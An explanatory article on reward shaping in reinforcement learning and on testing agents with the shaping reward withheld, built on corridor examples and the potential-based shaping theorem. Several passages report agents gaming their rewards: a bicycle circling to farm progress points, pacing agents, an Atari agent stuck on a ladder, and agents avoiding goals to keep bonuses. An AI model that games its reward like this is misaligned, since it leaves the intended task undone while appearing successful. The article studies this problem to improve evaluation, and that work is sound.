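# Withholding the shaping reward at evaluation: testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent has learned its task or follows the guiding signal

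## Shaping rewards, and the three ways a reward reaches an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, using numerical scores, called rewards, that follow its actions. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which an untrained program may almost never reach. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, which gives extra points for signs of progress, such as each step towards a goal. These points are an aid to training, and the finished program should not need them. In the withheld-reward test, an evaluator removes them after training and checks whether the program still completes the task. What the test can detect depends on how the shaping reward reached the program.

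### Agents, policies and returns

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and the environment is in a new state. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as one trip through a maze, followed by a reset. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

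An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a function that maps the agent's observation to a probability distribution over actions. The function is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the agent's return.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, illustrates these terms. The agent starts in cell 0 and the goal is cell 4. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. The episode ends when the agent enters cell 4, or after 20 steps. The task's own reward is +1 for entering cell 4 and 0 otherwise. An agent that goes straight to the goal takes four steps and gets an undiscounted return of 1, or a discounted return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 if γ is 0.9. Moving back one cell and then forward again on the way lowers the discounted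 return to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so discounting favours the shorter route.

The corridor's task reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only when the agent completes the task. A dense reward varies at most steps, so it carries information about progress. The Farama Foundation, which maintains widely used test environments, offers one robot-arm task in both forms. The dense reward is the negative of the distance between the arm's tip and the target. The sparse reward depends only on whether the tip is within 5 cm of the target.

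Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because every reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal by luck. Suppose an untrained agent in the corridor chooses left or right with equal probability. With no step limit, it needs 20 steps on average to reach cell 4. For a goal in cell *n* the average is *n*(*n* + 1), so reaching cell 100 takes an average of 10,100 steps.

That difficulty is real, but people can overstate it. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards* (2024) reports experiments on four robot platforms in which each robot received a constant negative reward until it reached the goal. The robots learned from scratch to act from camera images within two to three hours, and their policies could beat those trained on dense rewards, even when scored by the dense rewards. How often the untrained policy happened to reach the goal was a good early predictor of success, as one would expect from the coin-tossing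 arithmetic.

### What shaping adds, and how it goes wrong

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, define shaping as training the agent in a second problem with the same states, actions and dynamics but a different reward, R′ = R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the shaping reward. In the corridor, suppose F is +1 for each step towards the goal. The agent now earns a reward on its first step right, and walking straight to the goal gives an undiscounted return of 5, with 4 from shaping and 1 from reaching the goal.

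The second problem can have a different best policy. An agent that paces between cells 0 and 1 for all 20 steps collects a point on every other step, 10 in total, and never reaches the goal. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, pacing earns about 4.62 points, compared with about 4.17 for going straight to the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the best-known real case, a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles collecting the reward. Subtracting a point for each step back would remove the gain from pacing. Potential-based shaping, a general version of this repair, leaves the best policies unchanged.

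Most designers work by trial and error rather than from that theorem. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had arrived at their latest reward function this way. The paper also reports a study in which 30 experts wrote reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent must keep itself fed for as many of 200 steps as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst is a natural form of shaping, but if that reward is too high, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. Although the environment was far simpler than any of practical interest, 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policy departed from the task. This is good reason to check what an agent has learned from a shaping reward.

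### Three routes from reward to agent

During training, the learning algorithm uses the actions the agent tried and the rewards that followed to adjust the network's weights, making some actions more likely in some situations. The network does not need to receive the reward as data. In *Models Don't Get Reward* (2022), Sam Ringer writes that the model "never 'sees' the reward", which is only the mechanism that selects its parameters. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a similar case for policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms. Turner argues that reward builds the network's habits of computation, and that the trained network will not necessarily pursue reward itself.

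Withholding the reward on this route changes what the agent learns next. If the evaluator has frozen the policy's weights, the agent learns nothing more, so withholding the reward on this route has no effect.

Some agents also receive the reward as an input. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, that receives observations, past actions, rewards and signals that an episode has ended. They trained it slowly over many tasks so that it could then learn a new task quickly by updating its memory, without changing its weights. Ray, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, includes a memory network with a setting, "lstm_use_prev_reward", that controls whether the network receives the last reward as input.

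The input can also be a record of everything the agent has done so far. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the policy as π_θ(a_t | s_t, C_t), where s_t is the current state and C_t lists every earlier state, action and reward. The weights θ stay fixed while C_t grows. For a language model, the record can be plain text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a set-up in which the prompt contains the model's past attempts, each followed by its reward. In both cases, withholding the reward changes what the policy observes, and its actions may change at the next step. Reward information can also reach the policy without a dedicated channel, as when a game screen displays a running score, whether or not the designer intended it.

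Finally, the evaluator may use the reward to score the agent. Bahrpeyma describes the usual arrangement in shaping research, in which the agent trains on R + F and the researcher judges it on R alone. The evaluator can also use a signal that the agent never receives. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a robot-learning project, the researchers computed success from the true state of the simulator or task, which neither the policy nor the reward model could access during training. Removing the shaping reward from the score changes the recorded result but not the agent's behavior.

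This last point is easy to miss when an evaluator reports a result as a return. Suppose the evaluator removes the corridor's shaping reward and reports that the agent's return "fell from 5 to 1". An agent that takes the same four steps in both conditions produces that fall, because the four missing points are the shaping reward.

### Running the test

The basic procedure compares a trained agent with itself.

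1. Freeze the policy. No weight may change during the test. It also helps to switch off exploration noise, the random variation that training adds to actions, as the SOLE-R1 researchers did for their evaluations.
2. Draw up a list of starting states and random seeds. The corridor has a single start, but most environments do not. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the car begins at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4.
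3. Run one episode for each entry on the list with the shaping reward present, as in training.
4. Run the same list again with the shaping reward withheld. Everything else stays as it was, including the step limit and the rule that ends an episode at the goal.
5. Compare the success rates, and count the episodes whose outcome changed.

If an agent carries memory from one episode to the next, the evaluator also has to start both sets of episodes with the same memory. Otherwise, rewards from the first set could still influence the second. Duan and colleagues' network, for example, keeps its internal state between episodes of the same task.

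Matched runs of this kind are best known from work on training aids other than reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, added a correction to the agent's actions during training and then measured a "removal cost": the return with the correction minus the return without it, for the same trained agent on the same environment seeds. When the correction was linear, removing it barely lowered the return. When it came from a small nonlinear network, removing it lowered the normalised return by between 0.44 and 0.78. The comparison could show such a difference because the correction helped determine the agent's actions. Removing a shaping reward at evaluation can have a similar effect only if the agent receives that reward as an input.

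Evaluators usually replace the shaping reward with zero at every step, a constant penalty, or a success signal alone. A constant penalty is also a common way to define a task. Sutton and Barto mention −1 for every step spent in a maze, and Mountain Car gives −1 per step until the car reaches the hilltop or 200 steps have passed. The labels overlap, since many environments called "sparse", including the robot-arm task, give −1 everywhere except at the target. The undiscounted returns for the corridor are as follows.

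| Reward during the test | Rewards on the straight walk | Return, straight walk | Return, pacing for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping present | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant penalty | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −20 |
| Success signal only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

With shaping present, the pacing agent earns a higher return than the agent that walks straight to the goal, and with zero reward their returns are the same. The test should use the success rate instead, because it is 100% for the straight walk and 0% for pacing in every row.

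An agent that takes the reward as an input can respond differently to each replacement. In the shaped corridor, a zero followed a step that brought the agent no nearer to the goal, so the agent may have learned to treat zero as a sign of a wrong turn. A penalty of −1 never occurred there, so a policy's response to it can't be predicted. For example, a policy that walks right unless its last reward was negative would pass with zeros and fail with the penalty. The success signal is identical to zero until the agent enters cell 4, which ends the episode, so the two can differ in effect only for an agent that carries its memory into another episode. An evaluator who tries only one replacement should therefore name it, because the result may not hold for the others.

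### Withholding at test and ablating in training

Researchers more often remove a shaping reward by training a new agent without it. This training ablation is a standard control. Under Bahrpeyma's proposed reporting criteria, a researcher needs an unshaped baseline to credit a gain to the shaping signal rather than to some other difference in the training set-up.

In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a shaping reward substantially sped up learning on a task where the agent swings up a pole on a moving cart and keeps it balanced. The shaping reward was a term in the original cost function for the pole's distance from the target angle. The researchers ran five new training runs, changing only the definition of the cost. Without the distance term, the agents spent many episodes exploring before they found the low-cost region and began to improve, whereas good policies had appeared by episode 70 when the term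 was included.

That result doesn't show what the shaped agent relies on after training. A policy may have needed the shaping reward to find the goal but no longer need it. Conversely, an agent that could have learned from the sparse reward alone may have come to depend on the shaping reward if it received that reward as an input during training.

The two results also differ in scope, since an ablation describes a learning set-up and a withheld-reward test describes one trained policy, whatever set-up produced it. Booth and colleagues found that the effect of a reward function can change sharply with the set-up. Some of their reward functions produced good performance with a discount factor of 0.8 and poor performance with 0.99.

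### Two questions about a trained agent

The withheld-reward test checks whether an agent's behaviour depends on the reward shown to it, so an agent can pass without having learned to seek the goal. OpenAI, introducing its work on models that pursue whatever their grader rewards, cites a well-known example of the difference between the two. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

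The same mistake is possible in the corridor. A policy that always steps right reaches cell 4 every time, with or without the shaping reward, and so does a policy that reads the goal's position from its observation and heads for it. Only the second policy would turn round if the goal moved. Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on what an action leads to and on the present value of that outcome, a criterion psychologists first developed for animals. Removing the shaping reward while leaving the goal in place changes neither what an action leads to nor the value of that outcome.

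Interpreting a failure requires the same care. Consider a policy that steps right once and then continues only while its last reward was positive. It walks to the goal when it receives the shaping reward, but stops in cell 1 when it receives zeros. The test correctly detects this simple case of reward-conditioned behaviour. But another agent may have trained in corridors where the goal could be at either end, and learned to use its first rewards to find out which. It may also fail without those rewards, because it has lost the information it needs to find the goal.

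A failure also doesn't show that an agent values reward for its own sake. Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the shaped corridor, those two options would be pacing and walking. Once every reward is zero, pacing gives no reward either, so the agent no longer faces that choice.

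## What the mathematics says the test can detect

Designers want a shaping reward to speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies the shaping rewards that have this property in every environment. The theorem compares reward functions and does not cover what a trained agent does when the shaping reward is withheld. That depends on whether the agent receives the reward as an input and whether it is still learning.

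### Pacing and the bicycle

Suppose the corridor's prize rises from 1 to 10 and its step limit from 20 to 100, while each step towards the goal still gives +1 and each step away gives 0. Walking straight to the goal now earns 4 + 10 = 14 and ends the episode, whereas pacing between cells 0 and 1 for all 100 steps earns 50.

An agent that could count its steps would do better still. It could pace for 96 steps and then walk to the goal, collecting 48 + 4 + 10 = 62. A larger prize would not discourage this because, without discounting, the prize is worth as much at step 100 as at step 4. The agent's success rate would also be 100%, so evaluators should record episode lengths too.

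The circling bicycle was a case of the same fault. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a bicycle while riding it to a particular place. In the first experiments they did not punish it for riding away from the goal, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it nearer the goal and incurred no penalty on the rest. Later retellings often put the circles around the goal.

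A penalty for each step does not necessarily stop an agent from exploiting a shaping reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small version of the bicycle task in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for each step in the right direction makes a forward step worth +2 and leaves a backward step at −1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1 point, so with no limit on the number of trips, riding back and forth earns more than reaching the goal.

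### Paying for changes in a score

Ng and colleagues' solution is to attach a score to every state, called its potential and written Φ(s), and to pay the agent for changes in that score. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, the cell number can serve as the potential. Without discounting, the agent gains 1 for each step towards the goal and loses 1 for each step away, so 100 steps of pacing add up to zero. With γ = 0.9, stepping right from cell 0 to cell 1 gives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and stepping back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and cancels the gain. If the designer left γ out of the shaping reward and gave +1 and −1 instead, the pacing agent would collect a discounted total of about 0.53.

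The cancellation works for any path. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁), and so does that of every other state along the way. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

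Φ(s₀) is fixed before the first action, so the agent cannot influence it. In a task that never ends, the other term approaches zero as N grows, if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping then lowers every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policies remain the best.

Ng and colleagues' own proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, considers one decision at a time. It uses the Q-value of an action in a state, which is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The proof subtracts the state's potential, Φ(s), from both sides of the equation that defines the original Q-values, and rearranges the result into the equation that defines the shaped ones. So the shaped Q-value is always the original minus Φ(s). In cell 2, with a prize of 10 and γ = 0.9, stepping right is worth 9 and stepping left 7.29. Shaping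 turns these into 7 and 5.29. Both fall by 2, the potential of cell 2, so stepping right is still better by 1.71. The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so a policy that comes within a given margin of the best with shaping is within the same margin without it.

The theorem also has a converse, which Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Without assumptions about the environment's rewards and dynamics, only shaping equivalent to the potential-based kind is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other shaping rewards may still be harmless in a particular environment. If the agent could never move left in the corridor, for example, it could not exploit a +1 for each step right by going back and forth.

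None of this guarantees that an agent will learn the best policy in the time available. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which is about as helpful as a potential can be. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal when its initial Q-values were zero, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they were 1 or −1. The best policy was the same in all these runs. An agent can therefore fail its task after training with sound shaping, and its failure does not show that the reward function is flawed.

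### The end of the episode

In most test environments, episodes end, and then the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of zero, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets a higher shaped reward by choosing the end state whose original reward is zero.

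Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. The final step then subtracts the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. In the undiscounted corridor with a prize of 10, the rewards for walking straight to the goal become 1, 1, 1 and 7, where the 7 is the prize minus the potential of cell 3. The total is 10, the same as without shaping.

The rule has to cover time limits as well as goals. Suppose a designer uses five times the cell number as the potential and sets it to zero at the goal, but forgets to do the same when the 100-step limit ends the episode. An agent that is in cell 3 when time runs out keeps 15 points of shaping reward, more than the 10 it would have earned by reaching the goal.

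Taking the points back makes training harder, because an episode that made progress but failed ends up with the same total as one that made none. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, faced this problem with agents that followed written instructions in a grid world, such as putting a ball next to a key. They gave a bonus for relevant subtasks, at most once per subtask in each episode, and subtracted the bonuses only at the end of successful episodes. To keep failure from scoring higher than success, they derived a limit on the bonus, low enough that a failed episode with every subtask completed would still score less than the slowest possible success.

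Forbes and colleagues point out that the original proof covered only tasks that never end or that have a single fixed end state. They proved a broader version for episodic tasks, in which the potential may depend on anything, including the agent's training history. This version requires that the combined expected value of the two leftover terms not depend on the action the agent is choosing.

If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, withholding the shaping reward raises the discounted return by exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did, because the shaping terms telescope. In the corridor Φ(s₀) is zero, so the same walk scores 10 with or without shaping. If the score from the same start changes by an amount other than Φ(s₀), the agent behaved differently. This check does not work for plain progress bonuses, because the amount removed depends on the path.

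### Means treated as ends

Ng and colleagues' theorem allows a designer to use the true value of each state as the potential, and several researchers recommend using an approximation of it. But if the agent receives that value as a reward at every step, instead of being rewarded for changes in it, avoiding the goal can earn more than reaching it. If the agent in the corridor receives the cell number on each step, walking to the goal earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10 = 20, while going to cell 3 and then moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until step 100 earns 248.

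Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function conflates the two when it blends a state's true reward with its value, meaning the total reward a good policy would collect on average from that state onward.

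The main example has three states and never ends. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. Leaving takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and the worst stays at the instrumental goal and receives an average reward of −1 per step.

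Now suppose a designer changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to M/20. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, staying there earns 1 per step under the new reward. Moving on earns an average of only about 0.21, because the agent spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. An agent that maximises the new reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight blend of reward and value has this effect in their example if M is large enough and ε small enough. They attribute the problem to environments where the agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can often revisit states that have high value and well below average reward.

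Such rewards can come from shaping by hand or from learning a reward function from people's choices. In the usual learning method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward function as if they chose according to the rewards within each clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward includes the value of the state where the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for clips one step long, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

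Marklund and colleagues take their real example from Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who in 2018 trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a learned reward function that gave reward for being close to success, while success itself would have ended the game and the rewards. This explanation fits the behaviour well, but it is an interpretation. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight blends covers only the three-state example, and they expect their formal definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings.

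Withholding the learned reward from this agent after training would reveal nothing new if its weights were frozen and its policy did not take the reward as an input. The agent would fail to get the key with or without the reward, so its success rate with the reward present would already have shown the problem.

### What a constant penalty rewards

Under a constant penalty of −1 per step, an episode that ends at the goal after T steps has a discounted return of

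−(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the return is −3.44 for the straight walk of four steps, −4.69 for six steps and almost −10 for a hundred. Shorter episodes have higher returns, so the best policy takes the quickest route to the end of the episode. If the episode runs for a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, every policy gets the same return, so the penalty has no effect on which policy is best.

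The theory of potential-based shaping explains why the end of an episode matters so much. Müller and Kudenko note that a constant reward c is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is 10 in every state, and each step gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Proper potential-based shaping would set the potential to zero at the end, so the last step would give −10 and the discounted total would be −10 for an episode of any length. A real constant penalty gives only −1 for the last step. The difference, which is 10γᵀ when discounted to the start of a T-step episode, is the agent's entire incentive to finish early.

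That incentive applies to any ending. If cell 0 had a trapdoor that ended the episode in one step, an agent trained on the penalty alone would do best to jump through it, for a return of −1. If evaluators also used the penalty as the score, this quick failure would score higher than a success. The penalty defines the task correctly only if reaching the goal is the only way to finish early.

A constant penalty in training may also be too weak to outweigh a badly designed bonus. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trained agents on Mountain Car, where the car can climb the hill only by rocking back and forth. Besides the usual penalty, the agents received a reward for the car's current distance from the lowest point of the valley. The car swung higher early in training, but the final policies avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. When the researchers used the same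 distance as a potential, the agents no longer exploited it, but they learned no faster than without shaping. The researchers suspect that the negative rewards for rolling back down cancelled out the rewards for climbing.

A third version worked better. Its potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, so the car was not penalized for rolling back, and the agents learned to reach the goal sooner. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential of this kind, which never falls and has an upper limit, eventually stops distorting the best policy, because after some point it can hardly rise any further.

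### Frozen agents and agents that are still learning

Consider first a frozen policy that does not take the reward as an input. The probability that it produces a particular sequence of states and actions is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p gives the chance of each starting state, π is the policy and P describes how the environment responds. The product does not include the reward function, so replacing the rewards with zeros, penalties or random numbers does not change any of the probabilities. With matched random seeds, the agent takes the same steps. It may have stored an estimated return of 7.29 from cell 0 when the return is now 0, but it still acts on its stored estimates.

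Withholding the reward can't change such an agent's behaviour, so the agent passes the test whether it walks to the goal, paces, or pushes against the wall for 100 steps. A difference between the two conditions would indicate a fault in the test. The weights may not have been frozen, the seeds may not have matched, or the reward may have reached the policy through a displayed score or triggered the end of the episode. A planning program that uses the reward function to compare possible futures is different, because the reward affects its choices even though it isn't learning.

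An agent that is still learning does respond, because the replacement retrains it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, changes its estimate after each step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose the agent has correctly learned that stepping from cell 3 into the goal is worth 10, and the evaluator then sets all rewards to zero. With α = 0.1, each arrival at the goal multiplies the estimate by 0.9. After 20 updates it has fallen to 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. (Psychologists study a comparable decline in animals under the name of extinction.)

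The behaviour can break down much sooner. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for stepping left from cell 3 is 8.1, and it stays there as long as the agent never takes that step. The estimate for stepping right falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will turn back just short of the goal in its third or fourth episode. The agent knew the way to the goal and was unlearning it during the test, but an evaluator who forgot to freeze the weights could conclude that it had only ever followed the shaping reward.

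A constant penalty causes a similar disturbance at first, since the old estimates are too high for the new reward. Under zero reward, every estimate eventually falls to zero if the agent keeps trying all its actions, leaving it no reason to prefer any of them. Under the penalty, the estimates for stepping right instead settle at −1 in cell 3, −1.9 in cell 2, −2.71 in cell 1 and −3.44 in cell 0, and stepping left is worse everywhere, so the agent learns the shortest path. An agent that only paced under the shaping reward may therefore pass the test falsely, by learning to reach the goal during the evaluation itself.

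Researchers sometimes want to remove the shaping reward and continue training. For potential-based shaping, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A researcher can therefore switch off the shaping and add Φ(s) to each stored Q-value, and the agent will continue learning as it would have with the shaping on. The equivalence fails for potentials that change over time.

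### Agents that receive rewards as they act

When a frozen policy takes the last reward r as an input, the factors π(a | s) in the product become π(a | s, r). Replacing the reward can then change the agent's actions, unless the policy ignores that input. If the state contains everything relevant, as in the corridor, at least one optimal policy always ignores the reward, but training may not find it. While the shaping reward is present, the reward is always consistent with the state, and a policy that relies on either can get the same return. With γ = 0.9 and the cell number as the potential, the first three steps toward the goal give rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent's position can be worked out from the reward.

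The 1999 theorem does not determine what happens in the test, because it assumes that the agent observes the same things under both reward functions. When the agent observes its reward, changing the reward also changes its observations.

Lidayan and colleagues extended the theorem to agents that learn as they act, such as the network of Duan and colleagues, which adapts to a new task through its memory. They treat everything the agent has experienced so far, including its rewards, as part of the state. A designer can then define a potential φ over the whole history and give a shaping reward of γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}), where h_t is the history up to step t. They prove that shaping of this form, and only this form, is guaranteed to preserve the best way of learning in every such problem.

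They tested the idea on a task with two levers. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has ten pulls to find the better lever and collect rewards from it. An outer training algorithm adjusts the agent's network over many such tasks, with the probabilities assigned to the levers at random. Without shaping, the agents at first switched levers too often, so the researchers used shaping to encourage them to keep pulling the first lever that had given a reward. Using the number of pulls on that lever as a potential helped the agents learn a good strategy faster, and they still converged on the best one. Agents that received this number directly as a reward stayed with a bad lever whenever it happened to be the first to give a reward.

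In this set-up the agent observes the levers' payouts, but only the outer training algorithm receives the shaping reward, and the proof relies on that separation. Withholding the shaping reward from the finished agent would not affect its behaviour, just as with a policy that has no reward input. Replacing every reward with a constant would also remove the payouts, the agent's only way to tell the levers apart. No strategy could then average more than five payouts in ten pulls, compared with nine for an agent that knew the better lever from the start.

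## Policies that never see the reward

Most agents trained with a shaping reward never receive it as an input, so withholding it at evaluation does not change what the frozen policy does. Researchers usually train such an agent on a dense reward, freeze its policy and report how often it completes the task. This can reveal that an agent collects the shaped reward without completing the task, but it cannot show that the agent depends on seeing the reward.

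### Two scores for one policy

Researchers sometimes score such policies by reward. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a block and to lift one, using several reward schemes. To put all the policies on one scale, they calculated every policy's episode reward with the dense reward, even if it had trained on a sparse one. They also reported success rates, so the two scores can be compared.

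In the reaching task, the arm succeeds if it touches the block or comes within 3 cm of its centre. The dense reward per step is 1 within 3 cm and 1 − tanh(10d) further away, where d is the distance in metres. An episode lasts 200 steps. The policy trained on the sparse reward scored about 120 and the best scheme scored 175, but their success rates were 95% and 100%. The dense score depends on how long the gripper spends near the block, so an arm that arrives late loses many points even if it completes the task. An arm that stayed 4 cm from the block's centre without touching it would score 0.62 per step, or 124 per episode, without ever succeeding.

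The two scores agreed better on lifting. Policies trained only on the dense reward or only on the sparse reward both earned about 260 and succeeded 65% and 60% of the time, respectively. The best scheme earned about 350 and succeeded 99% of the time.

That scheme used the dense reward early in training and then switched to the sparse one. The dense reward relied on a camera-based estimate of the block's position, which was off by about 1.4 cm on average, and Luo and colleagues suggest that these errors held back the policies that kept training on the dense reward. Because the agent was still learning after the switch, the result supports switching rewards during training but does not show how a finished policy responds to losing a reward.

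### NormGym's progress reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored policies by success alone in *NormGym*, a grid-world benchmark in which a newcomer runs an errand among other characters while working out an unwritten local rule. The errand has two goals in order, such as reaching a café counter and then leaving by a door. There are 50 possible rules, or norms, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. Breaking the norm is possible, but it brings a penalty and a red cross that everyone can see for one step.

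The benchmark mainly tests language models but includes reinforcement-learning agents for comparison. For each norm, Li and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. They used two network designs, a plain one and a convolutional one suited to maps and images. Each agent trained for a million steps in the café. The sparse reward was +10 for each goal, −0.1 per step, −5 for a collision and −20 for breaking the norm. The dense reward also added 6 for each move that shortened the path to the current goal and subtracted 6 for each move that lengthened it.

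As Li and colleagues point out, this shaping reward is not discounted potential-based shaping, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. However, an agent would lose reward by pacing back and forth, because with their discount factor of 0.99, a step forward and a step back earn 6 − 5.94 = 0.06 in shaping reward and incur about 0.2 in step penalties.

In the final tests, the researchers froze the weights and removed the progress reward. They ran 150 episodes in the café and 150 in layouts the agents had not seen. Task success gave an episode full credit for reaching both goals and half credit for reaching one. Joint success required reaching both goals without breaking a norm.

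| Network and training reward | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Task success, new layouts | Joint success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, sparse | 10.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Plain, dense | 39.0% | 8.7% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
| Convolutional, sparse | 16.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional, dense | 54.7% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Task success rose in every comparison, but joint success did not. In the café, joint success rose from 12 to 13 episodes out of 150 for the plain network and fell from 19 to 11 for the convolutional one. Each norm had only one training run per condition, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

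The agents here did not need shaping to find the goal, which is its usual purpose. When Li and colleagues kept the sparse reward and removed the penalties for collisions and broken norms, task success in the café was 100% for the plain network and 98.3% for the convolutional one. With the penalties, both networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited.

The progress reward seems to have changed this by making it better to break the norm than to wait. Suppose the first goal is ten steps away and the agent breaks the norm once on the way. Without discounting, it earns 10 − 20 − 1 = −11 under the sparse reward, which is worse than the −1 for standing still for ten steps. The progress reward adds 60, making the total 49. Obeying the norm on the way to the same goal would still earn about 20 more. This account fits the test results, in which the shaped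 agents' joint success in the café (8.7% and 7.3%) was close to that of agents trained without penalties (6.7% and 8.7%).

Li and colleagues tested no policy with the progress reward present, so the table compares two training regimes. The policies did have similar guidance during the tests, because their observations include the length of the shortest path to the current goal, from which the progress reward is calculated. The observations also include a mark for the agent's own last violation, which in effect reveals the −20 penalty. To test whether a policy relies on this guidance, an evaluator would have to hide the path length or the mark.

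Task success was much lower on the new layouts, which are a harder test of what the agents had learned. But the layout, starting positions and goals all changed together, so the drop does not isolate the agents' response to the goal. Tests that move only the goal can isolate that response.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

NormGym's comparison used one learning algorithm and one size of progress reward. Its results may not generalise, because a reward function that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another, according to a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

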